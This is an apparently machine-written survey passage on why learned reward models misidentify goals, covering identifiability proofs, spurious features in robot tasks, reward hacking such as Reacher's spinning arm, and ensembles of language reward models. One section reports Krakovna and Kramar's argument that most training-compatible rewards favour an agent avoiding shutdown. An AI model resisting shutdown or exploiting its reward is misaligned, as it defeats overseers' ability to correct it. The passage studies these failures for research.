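General position is also a strong assumption. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that it usually fails when data have fewer dimensions than features. They prove that, in that case, half the sets of labels remain possible when the number of comparisons is twice the spanning dimension. The spanning dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space through the origin that contains the data. If the data consist of several pieces, the piece with the smallest spanning dimension sets the limit. Spanning dimension can exceed intrinsic dimension. For example, the cosine and sine of an angle trace a circle, which has one intrinsic dimension but spans two.

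If the differences in 100 features span only 20 dimensions, the limit falls from 200 comparisons to 40, and chance fits become much rarer. But the compared items never differ in the other 80 directions, so the weights there can take any value.

### Features that always move together

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) states that comparisons identify a linear Bradley-Terry reward only if the feature differences span the whole feature space. This condition fails when some features always vary together, as in the earlier example of two features that were equal in every behaviour compared.

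Suppose there are ten such features, one causal and nine companions. Each feature gets a weight of 0 or 1, and at least one weight must be 1, which leaves 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 possible rewards. All of them rank every comparison the same way. Dividing each reward by the number of features it uses also makes their scores identical, so more of the same data cannot distinguish the rewards.

Only one of the 1,023 rewards uses the causal feature alone. Another 511 combine it with other features, and the remaining 511 leave it out. An eleventh feature would bring the total to 2,047. If weights can be fractional or negative, there are infinitely many rewards.

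| How irrelevant features fit the labels | Size of the effect | Comparisons of the same kind needed to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| One feature matches by chance | d × 2^(−n) expected matches | log₂ d plus a margin |
| A weighted sum matches by chance | all sets of labels up to n = d, half at n = 2d | more than 2d |
| Features always move together | 2^d − 1 rewards with weights of 0 or 1 | no number is enough |

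Besides collecting comparisons in which the features differ, engineers can also ask people to judge the system's explanations of its scores in familiar situations. In the method Mahmud and colleagues propose, the system shows how much each feature contributed to its score for a person with dogs, and a human tester rejects the explanation if dogs carry too little weight. This can eliminate R1 without footage of a dog alone in traffic, as long as the tester can recognise the right explanation.

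### What unlimited data would settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with infinite data. They treat a data source as a function from rewards to data. If two rewards produce exactly the same data, no amount of data from that source can distinguish them, so the reward is only partially identifiable.

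Comparisons can leave little ambiguity about the reward. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and the data include every possible pair of trajectory fragments, each compared infinitely often. Skalse and colleagues prove that these data determine the reward of every step except those that cannot occur in the environment. The result depends on very flexible comparisons, including a single step against an empty trajectory, which engineers rarely ask people to make.

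If people compare only complete trajectories from the starting state, their comparisons also can't distinguish between rewards that differ by potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns a credit Φ to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. With almost no discounting, a cleaning robot might gain 5 points on entering the kitchen and lose them on leaving. Over a whole trajectory, the credits cancel except for the one at the start, so every trajectory from the same starting state changes by the same amount and the best policy is unaffected.

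This ambiguity is harmless. Under a general test from Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity does no damage in a given application if all the rewards that would produce the same data also lead to the same result there. For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, adding a constant to every score passes the test, even if the constant differs between prompts, because the same answer still scores highest.

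The same constant can change the best policy in a task that can end early or late. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches its goal. Adding two points per step turns the loss into a gain of one, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. Comparisons between fragments of equal length come out the same under both rewards, because the constant adds the same amount to each fragment. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) lists variable-length tasks among three cases in which even infinitely many comparisons may fail to identify a reward equivalent to the true one.

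Another of their cases is choice without noise. If people always pick the better option, the data show only the order of outcomes, say A above B above C. Scores of 10, 9 and 0 fit that order, and so do 10, 1 and 0. But suppose a policy must choose between B for certain and an equal chance of A or C, which is worth 5 on average under both sets of scores. B is worth 9 under the first set and 1 under the second, so the policy should choose B under the first and the gamble under the second. If people chose with Bradley-Terry noise instead, how often they picked B over A would show the size of the gap between them.

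Comparisons can also leave the scale of the reward undetermined. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model that learns both an average score and a spread for each answer. Multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same positive number leaves every preference probability unchanged. The scale matters if engineers weigh the reward against something else, such as a penalty for drifting away from the training data, though it does not affect which answer is best.

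All these results assume that people choose according to the model. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who sometimes fall back on a default, such as picking the more confident answer without checking it. If every pair of options can have its own default and its own level of attention, any reward can reproduce the observed choice probabilities exactly. A larger reward model, a prior over rewards or more labels of the same kind cannot remove this ambiguity. The result is this strong because the defaults are unrestricted, and measuring attention separately could narrow the possibilities.

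Infinite data can separate two rewards only if it covers situations where they differ. The strongest result of Skalse and colleagues assumes unlimited comparisons of everything that could happen. These would include dogs alone on the road, so they would separate R1 from R3. Unlimited recordings from the original driver would not, because that driver never meets a lone dog. Skalse and colleagues conclude that when a reward is learned in one environment and used in another with very different reachable states, the result depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit equally well.

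### When compatible rewards conflict

Some rewards that fit the same comparisons are not rivals. A reward for distance travelled in metres and one for distance in feet differ only in scale, so no policy can raise one without raising the other. But if two rewards are correlated only because of how engineers collected the data, a policy may raise one without raising the other.

In the ten-feature example, the number of rewards that lead the policy to raise the causal feature depends on how hard that feature is to raise compared with the others. Suppose the policy has a fixed amount of effort, and raising each feature by one point takes a different amount. Under a reward that gives equal weight to the features it uses, the best policy puts all its effort into the easiest of them. If the causal feature is the easiest of the ten, all 512 rewards that include it lead the policy to raise it. If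 it is the hardest, only the reward that uses no other feature does. Averaged over all possible orders of difficulty, the number is 102.3, a tenth of the 1,023 rewards.

Including the causal feature in the reward is not enough. A reward that gives helpfulness and length the same weight would predict people's choices perfectly in data where the helpful answers were always the long ones, but optimizing it will produce long answers if length is easier to increase than helpfulness.

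### From many rewards to a probable wrong one

Some researchers go further and argue that a learned objective is likely to be wrong because so many objectives fit the data. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) formalize this argument in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider the goals of an agent trained directly on rewards, but the same reasoning applies to reward models. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's actions in training were the best available.

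One illustration is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the far end of the level, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the rewards the agent receives. When experimenters moved the coin, trained agents ignored it and ran to the end.

Applied to a learned reward, the argument has these premises:

1. Many reward functions fit the training data.
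2. The learned reward is one of them.
3. Training selects among them at random.
4. The policy reaches situations in which they favour different behaviour.
5. Most of them favour bad behaviour in those situations.

Krakovna and Kramar prove a result that could support the last premise. Suppose an agent in a new situation can either shut down, which ends the episode, or carry on and reach any of n other states to which it can keep returning. If a compatible reward function makes shutdown the best choice, it must give the shutdown state a higher reward than any of those n states, because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. Swapping that reward with the reward of one of the n states produces a reward function under which the agent avoids shutdown. The new function is also compatible, since neither state occurred in training. Each compatible reward function that favours shutdown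 therefore has at least n counterparts that do not, so the share that avoid shutdown is at least n/(n + 1), or at least 90% when there are nine such states.

The proof requires that rewards are never negative, that the agent values the future highly, and that no training state is reachable from the new situation. The first assumption is substantial. If every step carried a loss, ending the episode early would be attractive, and adding a constant to every step's reward can turn gains into losses without changing any comparison between trajectories of equal length.

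The counts above support the claim that many reward functions fit the comparisons whenever features move together or there are fewer than about twice as many comparisons as features. The learned reward is roughly one of those functions, though penalties on the weights usually make it fit slightly worse than the best possible. Optimisation takes policies into new situations, but seldom into ones completely unlike those in training. For example, the feeding robot's spoon passed through familiar positions in front of the patient's mouth before reaching the back of the head. Whether most compatible rewards favour bad behaviour depends on the task. In the ten-feature example, the share that neglects the causal feature ranges from half to all but one.

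Random selection is the weakest premise. Krakovna and Kramar call it a simplifying assumption and list it among those they would like later work to relax.

### Whether learners prefer the right reward

One objection to counting the compatible rewards is that learning algorithms do not choose among them at random. They tend to find simple functions, and a reward that people can recognise in their own preferences may well be simpler than most of the alternatives. If so, we can infer little from the number of alternatives about which reward training will select.

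The objection is strong against chance combinations of features. A weighted sum of 100 irrelevant features is a complicated way to explain 100 choices that one causal feature would also explain, and an l1 penalty would normally select the single feature. The objection is much weaker when the competing rewards are equally simple. By Bayes' rule, if two rewards have the same likelihood, the data do not change their relative odds from the prior. Suppose the prior in the ten-feature example makes each additional feature ten times less likely. The ten single-feature rewards then share 63% of the probability, and the correct one gets 6.3%. That is far better than one in 1,023, but even an extreme preference for simplicity could not raise it above 10%, because the other nine single-feature rewards are just as simple.

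Removing the randomness doesn't solve the problem either. With an l2 penalty, training always selects the reward in the set that gives each of the ten features a weight of 0.1. A policy that optimises this reward raises whichever feature is easiest to raise. The penalty is also sensitive to units. If one companion feature has a range ten times as wide as the others, it accounts for 92% of the score, regardless of what people care about.

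The simplest reward may be the spurious one. In the driving example, R1 depends only on pedestrians, while the intended reward, R3, depends on pedestrians and dogs. A preference for fewer features therefore favors R1, which produces a car that does not stop for dogs. Which reward is simpler depends on the available features. If a pretrained vision network already had one feature that covered both people and animals, a reward close to R3 would be as simple as R1.

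In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, a researcher and co-founder of Aligned AI, imagines an AI system trained on videos of happy people. The objective "produce videos like these" explains the training data best because it fits them perfectly. "Make people happy" ranks lower on simplicity and fit, but Armstrong strongly believes, though he has not proved, that it ranks far above arbitrary alternatives such as tracking stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If he is right, simplicity narrows an enormous set of compatible rewards to a short list that includes the intended one, but often not in first place.

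He proposes having the algorithm produce that list. He calls the general task concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept learned from examples to situations where features that used to occur together no longer do. The algorithm generates several rewards that explain the data in different ways, then asks people which one they meant or chooses behaviour that does reasonably well on all of them. In CoinRun, a cautious agent would collect the coin and also go to the end of the level.

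Generating a useful list of candidates is difficult because data contain more features than people notice. In Armstrong's example, each image has one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but hundreds of fragments of the pen strokes would classify the images equally well. Unlabelled images can show which distinctions matter. If some of them have a zero above a one, the algorithm learns that the two digits can vary separately, and it can offer one candidate based on each digit.

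A cautious policy achieves less of what people want as the number of features grows. Suppose the policy in the ten-feature example can put in enough effort to raise one feature by ten points, and every feature takes the same effort to raise. If it maximises the lowest score that any of the 1,023 rewards gives, it raises every feature by one point. People get one point of what they wanted, compared with ten if the policy had maximised the correct reward and possibly none if it had maximised a wrong one. If negative weights are allowed, then for any behaviour in which the ten features differ, some compatible reward gives an arbitrarily low score. The only safe policy then keeps all ten equal, as they were in the training data.

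Armstrong accepts that in some cases there are too many candidates, and mistakes are too harmful, for the method to work. He thinks how often this happens is mainly an experimental question, and the same is true of the simplicity objection. Engineers can partly answer these questions by training several reward models from different random starts and checking where they disagree, but models biased towards the same spurious feature will agree and still be wrong.

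## Experiments that add and remove irrelevant features in robot tasks

In simulated robot tasks, experimenters write the true reward themselves, so they can check any policy against it. This lets them test directly which reward the training process selects from the compatible set. Tien and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of this kind, using the Reacher and Feeding tasks described earlier and Itch Scratching, in which a robot arm has to scratch a spot on a person's arm.

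### Checking a learned reward against the true one

The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward. They then replaced a share of its actions with random ones, from none to all in steps of 20%, to get trajectories that ranged from skilled to aimless. A program labelled every pair of trajectories according to the true reward, without errors. This gave 780 comparisons from 40 trajectories, 7,140 from 120 and 52,326 from 324. Another 60 trajectories gave 1,770 test comparisons.

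Tien and colleagues call a reward misidentified if it ranks the test comparisons accurately but produces a policy that does badly on the true reward. They also checked whether the reward model scored that policy above one trained on the true reward. If it did not, the reward might be sound, and the bad result would be due to the reinforcement learning algorithm failing to find the better policy.

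The table gives the results with 52,326 comparisons, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward | Learned scores of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

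In all three tasks, the reward model gave the higher score to the policy that did worse. More data did not help consistently. As the dataset grew from smallest to largest, the success rate rose from 5.7% to 60.3% in Feeding but never exceeded 1.3% in Itch Scratching. In Reacher, the success rate rose from 4% to 10%, but the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

Reward learning also failed in Lunar Lander, where only one of the nine features is irrelevant, so it can fail badly even without many irrelevant features. The reward model trained on the largest dataset had a test accuracy of 94.3%, but the policy trained with it averaged a true reward of −747, compared with 179 for a policy trained on the true reward.

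### How the arm came to spin

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun it as fast as it could. To find out why, Tien and colleagues computed how much a slight change in each input changed the learned score. The network had learned a small positive weight for the velocity of each joint because velocity and reward were slightly correlated in the training data. These weights had little effect on the scores at the speeds in that data, so they reduced the model's accuracy only slightly.

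Reinforcement learning then raised the velocity far beyond those speeds. If the weight were 0.02, for example, a velocity of 5 would add 0.1 to the score at each step, but a velocity of 200 would add 4. The true reward penalises torque, which should have discouraged spinning. The learned reward penalised torque at the joint that caused the spin, but it rewarded torque at the other joint in nearly every time step. It also increased when the fingertip moved away from the target in one direction.

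The model had still learned something about the task, since it correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. But the training data contained no fast spinning, so no label showed that a spinning arm is worse than one that reaches the target.

### Removing features and adding noise

Next, Tien and colleagues removed Reacher's eight irrelevant features from the reward model's input a few at a time, using the 7,140 comparisons. The policy's performance fell almost linearly with the number of irrelevant features left in. With only the five causal features, the policy did far better and stayed much closer to the training data. Test accuracy improved only slightly, so it barely reflected the difference in the policy. The method requires someone to know which features are irrelevant. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz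 and colleagues (2026) get this information from the reasons people give for their choices.

This test does not separate the effect of the number of irrelevant features from the effect of their correlations with the reward. Some of the features were spurious, so removing them both shrank the input and took away misleading signals.

Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, instead added features of pure random noise, which have no connection to the task. In Cheetah-run, a simulated robot with 17 features learns to run. A standard algorithm called PEBBLE, given 1,000 comparisons from a simulated teacher, achieved these true rewards:

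| Share of features that are noise | Total features (approximate) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17 | 765 |
| 50% | 34 | 678 |
| 70% | 57 | 474 |
| 90% | 170 | 238 |
| 95% | 340 | 109 |

Doubling the number of features by adding noise reduced the reward modestly, but a tenfold increase reduced it by more than two thirds. More comparisons recovered little of this loss. When 90% of the features were noise, 10,000 comparisons gave a true reward of 277. If the only problem were that ten times as many features need ten times as many comparisons, this should have recovered most of the lost reward.

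A likely explanation is that the noise also went into the policy's own inputs, so the robot had trouble learning to run regardless of the reward. Muslimani and colleagues tested a method that repeatedly cuts a network's weakest input connections and grows new ones elsewhere. Using it on the reward model alone raised the true reward from 238 to 265, a difference that could be due to chance. Using it only on the networks that learn the policy raised the true reward to 327, and using it on both raised it to 385. The experiment shows that irrelevant features harm the whole system, but it is weak evidence about how much of the harm comes from the reward model.

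Noise lowered PEBBLE's true reward more when it resembled real features. When Muslimani and colleagues drew each noise feature from the distribution of a real one, PEBBLE earned a true reward of 94 with 4,000 comparisons, compared with 263 for ordinary noise, though it varied widely between runs.

### Faults in the causal features

In Feeding, removing the irrelevant features did not help. The fault described earlier was in a causal feature, the signed difference between spoon and mouth, and a reward model restricted to causal features can still learn the wrong relationship between that feature and the reward. The estimated distribution shift was larger without the irrelevant features, at 7.0 compared with 4.7.

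Performance on Itch Scratching rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input feature that recorded whether a scratch had just happened. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough from its previous point of contact and does not press too hard. Without the added feature, the inputs still contained all the information needed to work this out, but the reward model never learned to combine it. Neither more comparisons, nor a larger network, nor the removal of irrelevant features fixed the problem. They suspect that the network had instead learned simpler correlations, involving a few variables, that held throughout the trajectories.

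The new feature made the input larger but the reward simpler, because a single weight replaced most of a rule that had combined contact, movement and force. The number of features alone therefore does not determine how hard a reward is to learn.

Leaving out causal features can hurt performance more than including irrelevant ones. When Tien and colleagues hid some of the causal features in another Feeding experiment, including those that describe what happens to the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The 97.3% is well above the 60.3% in the main experiment, so the set-ups probably differed, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

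A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the hidden features. The policy can succeed without observing the food if its reward depends on the food, but a reward model must observe the food to compute that reward. Engineers who remove features to avoid spurious correlations therefore risk a worse failure if they accidentally remove a causal one.

HalfCheetah, another running task, had a better outcome. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the reward model's inputs. With 780 comparisons, the reward model still scored the policy trained on it above a much better one. With 7,140 it scored the two about equally, and with 52,326 it scored the better policy clearly higher, at 816 to 191. The policy trained on the last reward model succeeded only 33% of the time, but reinforcement learning was at fault, since the reward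 model had ranked the policies correctly. More data of the same kind can be enough when the reward is simple and depends on a feature that is directly among the model's inputs.

### Noisy labels and larger networks

The experiments so far used perfect labels, but Tien and colleagues also simulated people who choose with Bradley-Terry noise, give less weight to the early part of a trajectory, skip pairs in which both options are poor, or make a mistake 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high, but the policies got much worse. Bradley-Terry noise reversed fewer than 3% of the labels but still severely harmed the policies, especially when irrelevant features were also present. In one comparison, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to a worse policy than one with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

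The earlier argument that Bradley-Terry noise helps identify a reward assumes unlimited comparisons. With a limited set of trajectories, a network can also use irrelevant features to fit reversed labels.

Larger networks did not reliably help either. Performance improved steadily with network size only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher, performance with the largest dataset rose at first but then fell below that of the smallest network. With small datasets, larger networks tended to do worse.

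### Two repairs that failed

The penalty for leaving the training data relied on a classifier that the researchers trained in advance and then froze. They tried penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10, and none helped, probably because the policy could find unfamiliar behaviour that the frozen classifier labelled as familiar.

Later work suggests that freezing the classifier may have been the problem. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) kept retraining the classifier as the policy changed, and penalised the policy for reaching states and actions that were rare under a reasonable starting policy. In a simulation of insulin dosing, optimising a flawed reward without a penalty gave a true reward of −599,000. The starting policy scored −72,600, the penalised policy −47,600, and a policy trained on the true reward −43,400.

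The two results are not directly comparable because the flawed reward in the insulin task, like most that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, was written by hand, whereas Tien and colleagues learned theirs from comparisons. Staying close to the starting policy also helps only if that policy is reasonably good. Tien and colleagues penalised distance from a dataset that included completely random behaviour, so a policy could stay close to much of the data and still fail. Even when such a penalty works, it leaves the reward model unchanged and only keeps the policy away from some of the model's errors.

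The other repair was to collect new comparisons as the policy learned. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the original trajectories, then continued training the reward model and the policy. Test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly. This is surprising because the new labels covered the behaviour the policy was using to exploit the reward. Each round may have corrected one exploit while the policy learned another, but the reported results do not establish this. Tien and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

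### Why held-out comparisons miss the fault

A test on held-out comparisons measures error on behaviour like that in the training set. Tien and colleagues showed that this can be misleading by using EPIC, a measure of the distance between two rewards that ignores differences in scale and potential shaping. The EPIC distance depends on the behaviour used to compute it. In Feeding, the reward model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training data (0.136) than the one trained on perfect labels (0.165). On the behaviour that policies reached during optimisation, the model trained on noisy labels was further away (0.164, against 0.130). A larger network also scored better than a smaller one on the training data but worse on the policy's behaviour.

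Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in 2025 why a low average error gives so little protection. They call a training distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below ε on it leads to a policy with regret below L. Error is the gap between learned and true reward, as a share of the true reward's range. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. A distribution D is safe if

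ε < ((1 − γ) / √2) × (range of J / range of R) × (min D) × L.

Here R is the true reward for one step, J is a policy's total discounted reward, γ is the discount factor, and min D is the share of training data on the rarest combination of state and action. The range of J is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the range of R, so the limit on ε is at most min D × L / √2. If the rarest combination makes up a millionth of the data and engineers will accept a regret of 10%, the average error must be below 0.00000007. The limit is tight to within a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax it much.

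This is the curse of dimensionality. With d independent features that each take ten values, the rarest combination can make up at most 10^(−d) of the data. Each new feature lowers this limit by a factor of ten, even if the feature is irrelevant and the data cover all the combinations evenly.

Fluri and colleagues show a related result that requires only one bad policy. If the states and actions that this policy visits make up less than ε of the training data, some reward model has an average error below ε and still makes the bad policy optimal. Suppose fast spinning made up 0.1% of Reacher's data. A reward model could be wrong about spinning by the full range of the true reward and exactly right about everything else, and its average error would be 0.1% of that range.

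Both worst-case results prove that a dangerous reward model could pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. The Reacher and Feeding experiments partly address this limitation, since ordinary training produced such models in both.

The policy's success is not a sufficient check on the reward model either. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model and a policy together in HalfCheetah, regularly collecting new comparisons of the policy's behaviour. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. With the number of comparisons held at 2,000, training the original policy for longer between rounds of labelling improved that policy but made the new one worse.

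This is probably because a well-trained policy generates mostly good behaviour, so few comparisons show how to get from bad behaviour to good, which a new policy still has to learn. McKinney and colleagues did not see the same effect in a small grid world, so the effect may depend on the task.

A second grid world, with two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, made the cause easier to see. The original policy mostly stayed in the room with the reward, so the comparisons included little data from the other room, and the network sometimes gave high scores to places there. Some new policies headed for those places and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models removed the failures because their errors in the unfamiliar room differed and partly cancelled out, but it would not remove an error that all five shared.

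### Larger reward models and physical robots

In small simulations, researchers can measure the true reward exactly, and perfect labels rule out human error as the cause of a failure. But these experiments cannot show how often the same failures would occur with human labels. The networks were also small and started from random weights, so they had no earlier training from which to learn what a spoon is for. Tien and colleagues generated all their main datasets by adding random actions to an expert's behaviour, so that procedure determined which spurious correlations the networks could pick up.

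Newer experiments use Robometer, a large pretrained model that scores a robot's behaviour from camera images and a written instruction. In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot had to open the middle one of several drawers. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85.0% of the time. When the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, the figure was 53.9%, barely better than chance. Such failures made up about a sixth of all failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

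Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. In most of its failures, the initial policy made little progress and scored low, so training shifted it towards anything that scored higher, including opening the wrong drawer. When Luo, Xu and colleagues used the simulator's own measure of task completion as the reward, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

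The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Over 120 trials, policies trained on Robometer's scores opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the initial policy. Success also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5%, so an engineer who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that the training was working.

In another study on a physical robot, the reward model Robometer responded to the background. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) had a robot stack cups in a scene that already contained some stacked cups. Robometer scored the task as about half done before the robot had moved anything. After training on these scores, the robot succeeded in one of 20 trials, down from nine before training.

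Thiruvenkadam and colleagues then trained Robometer further on examples of failure that they collected from robots, simulations and videos of people. Average success over three tasks rose from 40% with the original Robometer to between 60% and 73%, depending on the source of the failures. Scores on a separate set of 250 labelled robot trajectories only loosely predicted which versions of the reward model would train the best policies.

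## Spurious features and disagreement in language reward models

Nobody can list the features of a language reward model, so researchers cannot remove the irrelevant ones as Tien and colleagues did in Reacher. They also have no true reward to check a policy against. They can still train many reward models on the same comparisons and see where their scores differ. They can also change one property of an answer, such as its length, and see whether the score changes.

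### Reward models that differ only in their random seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were the first to show directly that human comparisons leave a language reward undetermined. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each combination of three model sizes (220 million to 3 billion parameters) and three tasks. Two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant, used human comparisons. The third, writing factually accurate summaries, used labels on single items.

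The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the same source. The largest ones ranked 71.4% of the Reddit comparisons correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Across all tasks and sizes, the standard deviation ranged from 0.3 to 1.2 points.

The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers to the same prompt. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time. This held at every size on both tasks that used comparisons.

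Some of this disagreement may be harmless, since several of the 16 answers could be equally good. A better test is how other reward models score the chosen answer. They tend to score it lower than the model that chose it, because picking the highest score favours answers that model overrates. But even among larger models, those with a different pretraining seed from the choosing model scored the answer lower than those with the same seed, so some of the errors came from pretraining.

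The reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning optimised a policy against one of them, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this by sampling five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps and comparing how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Models with different pretraining seeds again agreed less than those with the same seed.

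A likely explanation is that pretraining determines which features a network has available, and there are too few comparisons to correct for differences in those features. The finding stated in the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) fits this explanation.

Reward models can also disagree when they share all their features. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten output layers on one frozen language model, Gemma-2B, using the same 50,000 or so comparisons. In each of four sets of test prompts, the ten scores for a preferred answer had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 2-point gap between two answers means that people prefer the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. The gap between preferred and rejected answers also varied substantially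 across the output layers, so their scores differed by more than a constant.

Some of this disagreement was probably left over from the random starting weights, and longer training might have removed it. 50,000 comparisons should be enough to determine most of the 2,048 weights in each output layer. But training lasted only 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, so a weight could move by about 0.02 at most, which is roughly the usual size of a random starting weight in such a layer.

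### Averaging several reward models

In McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid world, averaging five reward models cancelled some of their errors. Such a group of models is called an ensemble. The simplest ways to combine the models' scores are to take their mean or median. A more cautious rule subtracts the standard deviation from the mean, which penalises answers that the models disagree about.

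Suppose five reward models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all of them score another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5, because of one high score. The second has the higher median, 2.5 to 2, and the higher mean minus standard deviation, 2.5 to 1.

These rules require the scores to be on a common scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, all of a reward model's scores for a prompt can be shifted by any constant, which would make a median meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

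An early study of ensembles had encouraging results. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that shared their pretraining, and deliberately made 25% of the training labels wrong. Overoptimisation occurs when the learned score keeps rising while the true reward falls. They saw none when they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers by the lowest of the five scores, or by the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Picking by the plain mean still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the first two rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy to prevent it.

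However, the "true" reward in that experiment was a larger reward model, which had also produced the labels. If the larger model scored long answers higher, for instance, length counted as truly valuable. The experiment could not reveal errors that this model passed on to all five members.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and found a smaller benefit from combining reward models. On Reddit summaries, they used a larger reward model to compare each chosen answer with one from the starting policy. The chosen answer scored higher 85.3% of the time when it was selected by a single reward model, 87.3% when selected by the mean of five models with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% when the five had different pretraining seeds. The rule for combining the models' scores made little difference, and the mean was usually among the best.

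The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead had the answers judged by a language model that had not seen those comparisons, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse.

Ensembles can also make the outcome of training more predictable. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 small policies on the mean of their ensemble's ten scores, and another 80 on the same mean plus a penalty for moving towards answers on which the scores disagreed. The penalty cut the share of policies that did worse than the starting policy from 29% to 5% but did not significantly change the average reward.

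### Errors that all members share

Averaging cannot remove an error that all the reward models in an ensemble share, and neither can the other rules for combining their scores. If all five models overrate an answer by the same amount, the mean and median are both too high by that amount, and the standard deviation does not change.

Eisenstein and colleagues found five such errors by inspecting what the policies wrote after reinforcement learning. On the assistant task, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data, but about half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which made false statements easier to avoid. Eisenstein and colleagues explain the errors by citing earlier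 findings that ensembles underestimate uncertainty on inputs far from the training data. Optimisation can move a policy's answers into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared error limits an ensemble. Suppose each of J reward models has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the mean's error is then

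σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the variance to a fifth. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6 of its original value, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5. In general, J models whose errors have correlation ρ reduce the variance as much as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models would, and this is called the effective number of models. In an audit of real evaluators, Afrin and Shihab found that four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. At the correlation this implies, about 0.56, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.8.

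The figure of 1.5 may be too low. Afrin and Shihab had no direct measure of quality in that audit, so they measured errors against another learned evaluator. They also prove that random error in such a reference measure looks exactly like an error shared by every model being tested. Comparing the models against two reference measures with independent errors would remove this distortion, but such pairs are hard to find in practice.

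Shared errors also matter more when a policy has more answers to choose from. If the mean's error is roughly normally distributed with variance v, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where K is the number of answers. This bound excludes any constant error that applies to every answer to the prompt. Raising K from 16 to 256 increases the bound by 41%.

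Disagreement among reward models cannot reveal an error they all share. Suppose every model scores lists one point too high. The scores would be the same if lists really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation using only the scores can distinguish the two cases, so engineers need outside evidence of quality, such as a checked answer to a maths problem.

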